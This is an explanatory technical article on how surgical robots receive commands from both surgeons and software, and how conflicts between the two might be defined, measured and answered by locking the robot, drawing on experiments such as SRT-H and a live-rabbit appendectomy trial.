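# Detecting conflict between surgeon and AI in robotic surgery, and locking the robot in response

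## How surgeon and software each command a surgical robot

A surgical robot is a set of motor-driven arms that hold instruments or a camera during an operation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the sale of medical devices, first cleared one in 1993, a camera-positioning system called AESOP, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). Since then, the surgeon has usually supplied every movement and the robot has reproduced it. Software can now supply some of the movements too, such as those for milling bone in human patients. In the laboratory, it has also carried out part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs.

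A robot that takes commands from both a surgeon and software can receive conflicting ones. For example, the surgeon may pull an instrument back while the software pushes it forward. One possible response is to lock the robot, so that it stops its motors, holds the instrument in place and accepts no new motion commands. Whether a robot could detect when to lock depends first on how commands reach the motors.

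### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument and back

In teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and instruments inside the patient follow those movements. The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive, works this way. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory version of the da Vinci, the da Vinci Research Kit, which has two hand controls, a tray of foot pedals, three instrument arms and a fourth arm for the camera.

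When the surgeon moves a hand, sensors in the hand control measure its new position and orientation, and how far the fingers have closed the grip. The surgeon also has pedals, one of which works the clutch. The clutch disconnects the hand controls from the instruments so that the surgeon can bring the hands back to a comfortable position. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) lists the data that fully describe the surgeon's side in recordings from the Versius, a rival robot: the poses of both hand controllers, the grip, the clutch, whether the controls are engaged, and the scaling of movement and rotation.

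Control software then turns the hand movement into a target for the instrument's tip. In its simplest form the rule is:

x_target = x₀ + s · R · (h − h₀)

Here h is the hand's current position, and h₀ and x₀ are the positions of the hand and tip when the surgeon last engaged the controls. R is a rotation that aligns the hand's directions with the camera's view, and s is the scale. With a scale of one third, the three centimetres become one. While the surgeon holds the clutch down, the target stays still, and on release the software records new values of h₀ and x₀. The same hand movement can therefore move the tip a long way, a short way or not at all. The robot has to infer the surgeon's command, which is the motion or force that results from the surgeon's hand, pedal or voice input once the software has applied the clutch and scale.

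The motors move only the joints, so the software next works out which joint positions would put the tip at the target. Each instrument arm of the research kit has six joints, plus the instrument's jaw. The shaft must also pivot about the small incision where it enters the body, or it will strain the abdominal wall. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, observe that one could already call this conversion from tip position to joint positions a form of automation, though the surgeon never notices it.

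Finally, the actuators, the motors that move the joints, drive each joint towards its target, but with a lag. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, measured this lag in a general-purpose arm that they had adapted for surgery. They found a pure delay of 85 milliseconds and then a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds, so such an arm needs nearly 0.3 seconds after a sudden command to cover 63% of the distance. The da Vinci Research Kit logs both target and actual values thirty times a second, and some gap between them is normal whenever the instrument moves. Any detector of disagreement has to allow for this gap.

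The surgeon gets feedback from the robot mainly by sight. A stereo camera inside the patient sends its picture to the console, and the surgeon sees where the instrument tip went and corrects its position. Touch has played a much smaller part, although that is changing. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive announced European clearance in September 2026 for instruments that pass pushing and pulling forces back to the hand controls of its newest model.

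Only data connects the console to the arms, so software can also control them. A program can compute its own target, the software command, and send it along the same path to the same motors. Yip and Das noted in 2017 that the da Vinci could already move by itself, though it had no approval to do so.

### When surgeon and robot hold the same tool

With a hands-on robot, the surgeon holds the tool directly instead of working from a console, and a robot arm holds it too. Stryker's Mako, an arm for joint replacement, lets the surgeon move the cutter freely until it reaches the edge of the planned cut, where the arm resists. Engineers call such a software boundary a virtual fixture. The Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, built for work as fine as retinal surgery, instead applies a counterforce in proportion to the force at the tool's tip, which damps the surgeon's tremor.

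In these hands-on machines, the surgeon pushes on the handle, the software commands torque from the motors, and the two together determine where the tool goes. A surgeon whose push conflicts with the Mako's software command feels firm resistance. At a teleoperation console, the surgeon may feel nothing during the same conflict unless the hand controls generate force feedback. The hands-on surgeon therefore has earlier warning of a conflict. But the surgeon's push is harder to distinguish from the tissue's resistance in a hands-on machine, because both act on one piece of metal, so the robot may need separate force sensors at the handle and the tip.

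Yip and Das class both robots as shared control, in which surgeon and software influence the same instrument at once. They distinguish this from supervised autonomy, in which software moves the instrument while a surgeon watches and can intervene. Their examples of supervised autonomy include ROBODOC, which mills the cavity for a knee implant following a plan the surgeon has checked, and CyberKnife, which aims beams of radiation at a tumour.

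Under shared control, the surgeon and the software both issue commands at every instant, so software can always compare them to detect disagreement. Under supervised autonomy, the surgeon's hands may be still for minutes, which can mean that the surgeon approves or has not noticed a problem. The first sign of disagreement may be a pedal press, a spoken word or a sudden grab at the controls.

Some systems alternate between control by the surgeon and control by software. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) reports a test in a live pig in which the surgeon steered a camera-holding robot by a handle to find a target. The robot then followed the instruments on its own for about ten seconds. Control switched within half a minute, and a conflict detector for such a robot would have to track whether the surgeon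 or the software was in control at each moment.

### Six levels of autonomy

Surgeons and engineers often grade robots on a six-level scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Jacobs (2026) describes the scale in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*. The examples below, from Level 1 up, follow the FDA review by Lee and colleagues.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
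|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon performs every function | Surgery with ordinary hand-held instruments |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control | da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon hands over a specific task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet once a treatment map is ready |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The surgeon selects a strategy and the robot performs it | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for knee and hip implants |
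| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes decisions under a surgeon's supervision | No FDA-cleared device up to December 2023 |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot needs no supervision | None |

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots. They placed 42 (86%) at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. The Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, which are tasks that can be planned fairly completely in advance. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and these features helped with tasks such as camera control and measurement. So the software that moves instruments in cleared robots has mostly followed a fixed program. The search ended in December 2023 and does not cover robots cleared since.

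Other raters use the scale differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, where Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1. *Surgery 4.0* rates both robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A robot that mills bone to an approved plan is at Level 3 if the surgeon's approval counts as the decision, and at Level 4 if the rating depends on whether anyone is holding the cutter.

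A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises, splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Surgeon and software can disagree over any of these. Software that selects the wrong duct needs a different correction from software that selects the right duct but cuts it clumsily. A single autonomy level does not distinguish these errors, so the four functions are more useful for thinking about conflict.

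Jacobs, a surgeon, goes further, claiming in an opinion column that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4". His evidence is an autonomous gallbladder removal in 2025, which was almost certainly a laboratory experiment on pig organs.

### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) automated one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts two tubes, the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood. A team led from Johns Hopkins University published it in *Science Robotics* in July 2025 (Kim, Chen and colleagues). The phase has 17 steps. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the first tube and makes one cut, returning to a home position after each of these four actions so that somebody can load a new clip or change the instrument. That makes eight steps, and the second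 tube takes another eight.

Small error rates compound over a long sequence. If each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time and no mistake were recoverable, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time. The team therefore put much of its effort into recovery. SRT-H has an upper and a lower neural network. According to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), the upper network writes two instructions in ordinary language, one for the task and one for correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and sets a flag that selects between them. The lower network turns the selected instruction into arm movements. The team trained SRT-H on roughly 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all, and many of them started from a deliberate mistake. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and the upper network redirects it to one.

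The researchers then tested the system on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it completed the phase on all eight without human intervention. With so few trials, this result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 63% (the exact 95% confidence interval). The conditions were also easier than in live surgery. The organs were ex vivo (outside a living body), so there was no breathing motion or bleeding, although the team used red dye to imitate blood. For the training recordings, Hansen and colleagues report that people dissected the tubes free beforehand, a third arm held the tissue still, and the group left out about 10% of specimens because of awkward anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct.

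A person can also correct SRT-H by voice. Danford (2025) gives the example of "grab the gallbladder head", a command the robot responded to in real time. A spoken correction counts as a surgeon's command, and it may contradict what the upper network would have chosen. But the lower network receives only one instruction at a time, so it cannot compare the two, and the arms carry out whichever one it receives.

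### Software in living animals

No trial of SRT-H in a living animal or a person appears to have followed. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists suturing, bile duct dissection, gauze retrieval and injection into the retina among the tasks that other robots have performed autonomously in live animals. The system described in that paper directed the camera through complete kidney removals in live pigs. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* which found that the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery had not gone beyond animal tissue and preclinical animal models.

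The closest thing to a successor is the work of Yee and colleagues in Seoul, whose robot removed the appendix from live rabbits. They fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network then controlled two robot arms to operate on four other rabbits, cutting the tissue by electrosurgery, which heats it with a high-frequency current. It completed the operation in three of them, with between 15 and 34 seconds of autonomous control. In the fourth, a safety check on the arm's joints aborted the attempt before the network had moved anything, and a surgeon did the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

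In this trial, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the software which phase the operation was in, and could take back control at any moment. The researchers had meant the software to work out the phase from the camera image, but in the live rabbits its estimate agreed with the surgeon's on only 24.6% of control steps, so the surgeon's keypress replaced it. This is a high rate of disagreement between surgeon and software, measured during a real operation, though it concerns the phase rather than the movement of the arm.

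The rabbit robot also had an interlock, a mechanism that permits an action only while stated conditions hold. The cutting current could switch on only if the network's request for it exceeded a threshold twice in a row while the instrument's jaw was closed, the system was armed and an operator's own interlock was satisfied. A separate rule aborted the run if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from its pivot point. Under software control, it never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres. Every reading above the limit that day came while a human was teleoperating the arms, so a lock that applied the same rule to human and software control would have stopped only the human operators.

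### The question of disagreement

Parts of a conflict lock thus exist in separate machines: a boundary that pushes back, a keypress that overrides the software, and a limit that aborts a run. No marketed device or published trial appears to combine touch, vision and a direct comparison of the surgeon's and software's commands in one lock. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical robots slow down, stop or return control to the clinician when sensor data conflict or confidence falls. The principle seems sound, but it leaves almost all of the engineering open, starting with how large a disagreement must be to count as a conflict.

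Once the robot detects a conflict between the surgeon's commands and the software's, it still has to determine how to respond. If the surgeon is pulling back because of bleeding that the software has failed to register, the software should yield at once. If the surgeon's hand has slipped, the software's command is safer. The motors can receive the same conflicting commands in both cases, with two target positions a centimetre apart and the instrument already inside the patient.

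## What counts as a conflict between surgeon and software

The distance between the surgeon's target position and the software's cannot define a conflict on its own. A gap of a centimetre may be harmless if the surgeon is crossing open space towards the gallbladder and the software is heading for the same spot along a wider curve, because the gap closes by itself. The same gap could be dangerous beside an artery.

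A more useful definition has three conditions: the surgeon and the software are commanding the same instrument at the same time, their commands differ by more than ordinary variation, and the difference lasts. The third condition follows *From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026), which defines a conflict state as sustained misalignment between human and machine. This condition excludes the brief differences that arise when one side starts a movement slightly before the other. How large and how long a difference must be to set off an alarm is a separate problem.

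De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Trial-by-trial Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, studied people making repetitive movements while a remote-control device guided their hands along a path. Forces rose whenever a person's preferred path differed from the guided one. Guidance along each person's own path reduced the clashes but did not end them, because people changed their preferred path once they were guided. The study had only 12 subjects, but it suggests that even a robot fitted to one surgeon's habits would register some disagreement in normal use.

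The definition does not specify who is right. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* points out that a conflict is a nuisance when the human is right but desirable when the machine is right, because it can then warn the operator or prevent an error.

### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest kind of conflict is opposed motion, in which either the surgeon or the software pulls back while the other pushes forward. A robot can detect this from the two commands alone.

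A difference in goals is harder to detect. If the surgeon is heading for the bile duct and the software for the artery beside it, their commands will nearly match for most of the way. Varga and colleagues simulated a simple case in which a human and an automatic controller steered one point towards goals 0.6 units apart, with their inputs weighted equally. The point reached neither goal. Judging by the published settings, it stopped about 0.25 units from the human's goal, where the two inputs were equal and opposite. The conflict disappeared when the controller moved its goal towards the human's by up to 2% of the remaining gap every 25 milliseconds. But the simulation supplied the controller with the human's goal, which a surgical robot would have to infer.

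Software that pursues a different goal from its user's can slow the user down. *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses* (Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) tested ten able-bodied people who grasped objects with an artificial hand while software turned its wrist into position. The researchers then secretly added an error of 60 degrees to the software's target. In one mode, the software turned back a joint that the user had just corrected, and the user had to correct it again. With the large error, all three ways of sharing control were slower than control by the user alone. The error caused the least delay in the mode that switched the software off whenever the user gave a command, adding a median of 3.1 seconds per grasp, compared with 6.3 and 9.1 seconds in the other two.

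The surgeon and the software can also share a goal but identify the anatomy differently. The goal may be to clip the bile duct, for example, when the software has labelled the artery as the duct. The rabbit experiment in Seoul produced a related disagreement about which phase the operation had reached. Comparing commands can miss such differences. If the surgeon approaches a tube believing it is the duct, and the software approaches the same tube after labelling it the artery, their motions match and the comparison detects no conflict.

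Finally, it can be unclear who is in control. *Share control of surgery robot master manipulator guiding tool* (Fracczak, Szaniewski and Podsedkowski, 2019) discusses a suturing system in which the surgeon pushes the needle through the tissue with one arm. Software then moves a second arm to find and grab the needle, and the surgeon takes over that arm. If the software grabs the needle while the surgeon is still correcting the stitch, the suture may be wrong. The surgeon and the software are following the same plan, but the software has acted too early. The artificial hand carries a similar risk, because in its most robust mode the software resumed control 1.5 seconds after the user's last command. Under the same rule, a surgical robot's instrument could start moving while the surgeon paused to think.

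### Faults and ordinary corrections

To find a conflict, the robot has to compare the surgeon's command with the software's before either reaches the motors. A hardware fault is a mismatch between a command and what the robot does. If surgeon and software both command 3 millimetres per second and the instrument tip stays still, there is a fault but no conflict. Engineers look for such faults in the residual, the difference between the motion a model predicts and the motion sensors measure.

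The distinction fails if a sensor in the hand control breaks. A stuck sensor can produce a command the surgeon never gave, which looks exactly like a conflict. A second, independent sensor on the same joint would help expose the fault.

Ordinary corrections are much more common than faults. For example, the surgeon nudges the tip a millimetre sideways, and the software continues towards the same goal from the new position. The spoken corrections to SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut the tubes of pig gallbladders, were of this type. A correction becomes a conflict when the software keeps undoing it, as happened with the artificial hand.

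### Measuring opposition

Suppose the robot has converted both commands into velocities of the instrument's tip, after applying the clutch and the scale. Call the surgeon's velocity h and the software's r. The cosine of the angle between them is:

cos θ = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The part of r that opposes h is:

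r_opp = max(0, −(h · r) / |h|)

For example, suppose the surgeon commands h = (3, 0) and the software commands r = (−2, 1), in millimetres per second, with forward motion first and rightward motion second. Then h · r is −6, |h| is 3 and |r| is about 2.24, so the cosine is about −0.89 and the angle is about 153 degrees. The opposing part of r is 2 millimetres per second, and the sideways part is 1 millimetre per second.

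The cosine does not depend on the magnitude of the commands. If both commands shrink to a hundredth of these values, which might be only sensor noise, the cosine is still −0.89. Varga and colleagues therefore rescale the cosine to an opposition score from 0 to 1 and multiply it by E / (E + δ), where E is the sum of the two squared magnitudes and δ is a small constant. With their δ of 0.01, the example scores 0.95 at full magnitude and about 0.12 at a hundredth of it. They add a second score for differences in magnitude, to also detect a strong command paired with a weak one.

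A surgeon commands grip and rotation as well as tip velocity. If the surgeon opens the instrument's jaws while the software closes them, the tip may not move, so a detector would need separate comparisons for grip and rotation.

### Blending the two commands

Many shared-control systems do not stop when the commands differ. They blend them:

u = a·h + (1 − a)·r

Here u is the velocity sent to the motors and a is the surgeon's share of control, between 0 and 1. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still counts this way of sharing control among the most widely used methods in robotics generally. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that giving one side full control is the special case where a is 0 or 1.

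Blending keeps the instrument moving, averages out small differences, and requires no reset. It works well when the two commands are close. In the example above, however, a = 0.5 gives u = (0.5, 0.5), so the tip moves diagonally forward and to the right at 0.7 millimetres per second, a motion that neither the surgeon nor the software commanded.

A fixed share is also risky in an emergency. Fracczak and colleagues warn that the surgeon must then compensate for the software's movement as well as make the correction. If a is 0.5 and the software commands an advance of 2 millimetres per second, the surgeon must command a retreat of 22 millimetres per second to make the tip retreat at 10.

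Averaging can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. Suppose a blood vessel lies straight ahead, and the surgeon commands (5, −2) to pass it on the left while the software commands (5, 2) to pass it on the right. The equal blend is (5, 0), which runs into the vessel. The cosine is 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees, and the opposing part of r is zero, so a detector that checked only for opposed motion would miss this conflict. To catch it, the robot has to project both paths forward and check whether they pass on different sides of a structure the instrument must avoid.

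*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) mathematically analyses taking a weighted average of human and software commands, for vehicles such as powered wheelchairs moving through crowds. If the two have nearly equal weight, the average may be unsafe. Giving the software much more weight overrides safe human choices, while giving the human much more weight leaves little assistance. Trautman proposes that the software keep several candidate routes instead of only its best one, and multiply each route's score by a factor that falls as the route gets further from the human's.

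In the vessel case, suppose the software scores a route 4 millimetres to the right at 0.6 and one 5 millimetres to the left at 0.4, and the surgeon is aiming 4 millimetres to the left. If the factor is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance in millimetres between the software's route and the surgeon's, the right-hand route's score falls to about 0.0002 and the left-hand one's only to 0.35. The software therefore chooses the left-hand route, on the surgeon's side. Trautman ran no experiments. The method needs a candidate route on the surgeon's side, and if the software's map of the anatomy shows no safe passage there, the conflict remains.

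Some commands have no average at all. A robot cannot half-fire a clip because the surgeon has said no and the software yes.

In surgery, engineers more often use virtual fixtures, which *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) calls the dominant mechanism for shared control. A fixture can guard a boundary, as on the Mako, or hold the tool to a path. But operators sometimes leave the path on purpose, to explore, change strategy or recover from a mistake. *SoftNash* (2025) notes that a rigid fixture may then push back hard, so that the human and robot work against each other.

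### Opposed commands with real operators

The most direct measurements of opposed commands in a surgical setting come from *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, October 2026). Zhang, Handwerker and Varga simulated an instrument that had to follow a straight path, go around a rigid obstacle and rejoin the path. A human side and a robot side each applied a force of up to 0.04 newtons in each direction, and the simulator added the two, which is equivalent to blending them equally, apart from a factor of two.

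The robot side learned by trial and error. Two of the training methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, subtracted penalties from the reward when the robot came too close to the obstacle. The third, the epigraph method, treated clearance as a separate constraint, so faster progress could not make up for a collision. During training, the human side was either a fixed formula, which pulled the tip along the path like a damped spring, or a second network that learned together with the robot.

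In simulation, rMAPPO generally followed the path best and the epigraph method kept further from the obstacle. When the researchers replaced the sphere used in training with a displaced cube, the rMAPPO robot was in collision for 1.1% of the time steps, while the epigraph robot never collided. On a harder obstacle, a perforated cone, the epigraph robot again avoided collisions, but it strayed about 26 millimetres from the planned path, compared with 8 for rMAPPO. No run on that obstacle finished within the required 10 millimetres of the goal.

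Zhang and colleagues then froze one robot policy from each of the six combinations and replaced the simulated human with two real operators, who moved a hand controller. Each operator made five attempts with each policy on the spherical obstacle, for a total of 60 attempts. The researchers calculated the cosine between the two forces whenever both exceeded 0.001 newtons.

| Training method | Human side in training | Attempts completed | Mean cosine | Time in opposition | Steps in collision |
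|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed formula | 10 of 10 | −0.06 | 59% | 1.9% |
| MADDPG | Learned | 9 of 10 | −0.74 | 90% | 0% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed formula | 10 of 10 | −0.32 | 69% | 2.1% |
| rMAPPO | Learned | 7 of 10 | −0.95 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Epigraph | Fixed formula | 10 of 10 | 0.31 | 26% | 0% |
| Epigraph | Learned | 10 of 10 | −0.66 | 94% | 0% |

With every method, the robot opposed real operators more if it had trained with a learned partner. Attempts also took longer after this training, averaging 11 to 15 seconds instead of 9 to 10. The robot presumably opposed people more because it had adapted to the learned partner's habits, which they did not share. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) warns more generally that coordination may suffer when people do not behave as the robot's model assumes.

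A policy's opposition to the operators was a poor predictor of danger. The epigraph policy with a learned partner opposed the operators 94% of the time, yet the operators completed all ten attempts without a collision. With MADDPG and rMAPPO, the policies that opposed the operators more also collided less. A lock that tripped on every negative cosine would have interrupted many successful attempts and given the operators little information about the obstacle.

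These figures need caution because there were only two operators, who had also supplied the data for calibrating the controller. The hand controller also could not measure force, so the researchers reconstructed the human command from the differences in position and speed between the hand and the tip, as if a damped spring joined the two. If an operator holds still while the software pushes the tip to the right, the imaginary spring pulls it back to the left, and the calculation records a human force opposing the software. Some of the measured opposition may therefore come from the method. The researchers used the same reconstruction for all six policies, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the absolute values.

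### When confidence sets the blend

The surgeon's share of control does not have to be fixed. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, built an assistant for the da Vinci Research Kit that adjusts the share continuously. It estimates the position the user is aiming for and blends it with a target of its own:

target = λ · (software's target) + (1 − λ) · (user's estimated target)

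The software's share, λ, depends on how reliably the camera has been tracking two printed markers, one on the instrument and one on the artificial tissue. The software keeps two running totals, α for moments when it detects at least one marker and β for moments when it detects neither, and sets λ = α / (α + β). If both totals start at 1 and each moment adds 1 to its total, then eight moments with a marker in view and two without give λ = 9/12, or 0.75. The researchers tuned the real system's increments by hand.

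A neural network classifies the user's movements into four steps of suturing: positioning the needle, pushing it in, pulling it out and handing it over. The step determines which directions of movement the software may influence. During the push, for instance, the software restrains movement along the wound and leaves the other directions to the user. If the movement matches none of the steps, λ drops to zero and the user has full control.

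Seven novices, a medical student and a neurosurgeon each sewed four stitches with and without the assistant. None had used a surgical robot before the study's training sessions. With the assistant, the novices' average time per stitch fell from 223 to 156 seconds, and their error in the needle's angle during the push fell from 29 degrees to 7. The neurosurgeon's angle error fell from 34 degrees to 2. The conditions probably favoured the assistant, since the researchers had given users a 50-millisecond delay and a flat picture instead of a stereo one.

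The assistant helped even though the network identified the step correctly only about 65 to 67% of the time in live use, against 81% in validation. In the other third, the software could be working toward the target for the wrong step, which is a conflict of goals by the definition above. λ does not protect against this, because it measures whether the camera can see the markers, not whether the user agrees. If both markers are visible and the network selects the wrong step, the software keeps a large share of control. Hu and colleagues did not report how often the two targets clashed, but a detector could measure this, since the system already calculates both targets before blending them.

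### Three cases that test the definition

A surgeon may withdraw the instrument to get a clearer view while the software is advancing it towards the duct. If the software keeps commanding forward motion, the cosine is close to −1 and the difference lasts, so this is a conflict even though the surgeon still plans to clip the duct that the software is targeting. If the software pauses as soon as the surgeon withdraws, there is only one command and no conflict. Whether a routine look counts as a conflict therefore depends largely on how the designers made the software respond to a withdrawal.

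A slip of the hand is harder to classify, because the hand control registers it as a command. It can count as a conflict, and detecting it is useful because the software's motion is the better one. But requiring the difference to last works badly here. If the hand jerks at 100 millimetres per second and the robot scales motion down to a third, the tip can travel more than 3 millimetres in a tenth of a second. A detector that waits longer than that may react too late to prevent harm. Sudden, fast movements probably need a separate speed limit that does not depend on comparison with the software.

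If the surgeon's hands don't move during supervised autonomy, h is zero and the cosine is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The score for differences in magnitude stays at its maximum while the software works alone, even though the surgeon has asked it to do so. By the definition above, this is not a conflict because only one side is issuing a command, but a surgeon who keeps still does not necessarily approve of what the software is doing.

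Designers can address this ambiguity by letting the robot move only while the surgeon is participating. Fracczak and colleagues adopt a strict rule that the robot must not continue the operation if the surgeon is not moving the controls. This removes the ambiguity but also rules out supervised autonomy. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) propose a looser condition for bone surgery. Their system tracks the surgeon's gaze and lets the robot work autonomously only while the surgeon is concentrating on the task. A lock could use the gaze signal as an interlock alongside the conflict detector, although a surgeon can look straight at an error without recognising it.

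## Comparing touch with vision

Comparing commands can show that the surgeon and the software disagree, but not which of them has misjudged the tissue. To find out, the robot needs evidence about the tissue, which comes mainly from force sensors and the camera. If these contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the surgeon or the software may be wrong too if they rely on it.

### What touch and vision mean

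"Touch" can refer to the force of the surgeon's hand on the controls or to the force of the instrument on the patient's tissue. The hand's force is part of the surgeon's command, while the instrument's force is evidence about the patient, because a sudden rise usually means the tip has hit something.

With force feedback, the hand control pushes back when the instrument presses on tissue, so the surgeon has to push just to keep the hand still. Software that reads a force sensor in the hand control could misclassify this push as an attempt to advance the instrument. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* (Hulin, Panzirsch et al., 2021) describes a related problem from an experiment with the International Space Station, in which two operators handled an object together and each felt the other's intention as a force. The challenge was to distinguish that force from the force of the remote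 robot's contact with the object. A surgical robot generates the feedback force itself, so its software can subtract this force before inferring the surgeon's command.

"Vision" is also ambiguous. It can mean the scene that software reconstructs from the camera, such as a three-dimensional surface with the bile duct labelled, or what the surgeon sees and understands. Surgeons who cannot feel the tissue learn to judge force from how it stretches. *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (Servais, Rashidi and colleagues, 2024) calls this skill visual haptics. No sensor measures the surgeon's judgement, so the robot receives it only through the surgeon's commands.

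The comparison that a robot can make directly is therefore between the instrument's force on the tissue and the reconstructed scene.

### Measuring force at the tip

The most direct way to measure force is with a sensor in the instrument. Strain gauges, whose electrical resistance changes as metal deforms, are cheap, but temperature changes and the current from electrosurgery can disturb them. Optical fibres are less vulnerable but more expensive. A robot can also estimate the force without a sensor in the instrument, by comparing the torque its motors produce with the torque a model predicts for the same movement in empty space. The software attributes the difference to contact with tissue.

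Friction makes both methods harder. Thin cables run through the shaft to move the wrist and jaws, and their tension can far exceed the force on the tissue. Yang, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Shaft-integrated Force Sensing with Transformer-based Dynamics Compensation for Telesurgery*, fitted a commercial sensor into the shaft of a da Vinci forceps. In their bench tests, compression inside the shaft came within 15 newtons of the sensor's overload limit of nearly 100 newtons, although the force at the tip never exceeded 5 newtons in any of the three directions they measured. (One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.)

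The researchers trained a neural network to separate the tip force from the cable forces, using the sensor's readings and the joints' positions, speeds and motor torques. When a person teleoperated the instrument, the typical error was below 0.2 newtons sideways and 0.4 newtons along the shaft. A method that used only the robot's own joint data had errors of up to about 0.85 newtons.

A live detector might do worse. The researchers smoothed their estimates with a 0.71-second filter that used readings from before and after each moment. During an operation, the robot would have to wait about a third of a second for the later readings or accept a noisier estimate. The researchers also reset the zero point before each run by holding the instrument still in free space. A surgical robot would need similar moments without contact, which may not occur while an instrument holds back an organ for an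 hour.

### Measuring depth with a camera

A stereo camera estimates depth from the small shift, or disparity, between its left and right images:

Z = f · b / d

A small error in the disparity d, measured in pixels, causes an error in the distance to the tissue Z that is about Z² / (f · b) times as large, where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the two lenses. With illustrative values of f = 1,000 pixels and b = 5 millimetres, tissue 100 millimetres away has a disparity of 50 pixels, and a one-pixel mismatch shifts the estimated surface by about 2 millimetres. At 50 millimetres, the same mismatch shifts it by only 0.5 millimetres.

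The software can measure disparity only if it finds the same spot in both images. Glare and smooth, wet tissue make this difficult, smoke from electrosurgery reduces contrast, and instruments cover part of the view. Pooled blood can cause a subtler error, because the camera may accurately measure the surface of the blood while the tissue lies several millimetres below.

Even a perfect reconstruction omits an artery hidden under fat. Software can add hidden structures from a preoperative scan, but it must first align the scan with the patient. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, report that current robots typically carry out their plans without independently checking this alignment. One automated check they review failed in over 6% of cases. Touch could in principle expose some alignment errors, for instance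 when the instrument meets bone where the reconstruction shows none.

Images also arrive late. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds, and processing adds to the delay. If the reconstruction is 200 milliseconds old and the tissue is moving at 10 millimetres per second, the delay alone creates a 2-millimetre difference between the tissue positions given by vision and touch. *VTouch++* (2026), a dataset for general robotics, timestamps every reading and aligns all the streams to the clock of the robot's control loop. The robot therefore compares readings from the same moment, but this doesn't shorten the image delay.

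### Force feedback on the da Vinci 5

Surgeons have missed the sense of touch since the first da Vinci operations. *Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues* found complaints about its loss in 16 of 19 early clinical studies. The da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in March 2024, partly restores touch. Its force feedback instruments contain strain gauges near the tip that measure pushing and pulling in three directions. The hand controls reproduce those forces at a low, medium or high setting, or not at all. In July 2025, the FDA also cleared an on-screen gauge that displays the force (FDA, 2025).

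According to Servais and colleagues, the system's instruments give no feedback about grip and no tactile sensation, such as texture. A surgeon could therefore crush a vessel between the jaws without feeling it through the controls. Users also typically notice forces only above about 0.5 newtons.

Little has been published on the sensors' accuracy. The FDA summary for the original clearance, which appears in Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000, da Vinci Insufflator and Tube Set* (2024), gives no error for the force measurement. The summary for revised instruments cleared in March 2026, in Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* (2026), gives none either. It lists sensor verification among the bench tests and records a pass for all of them.

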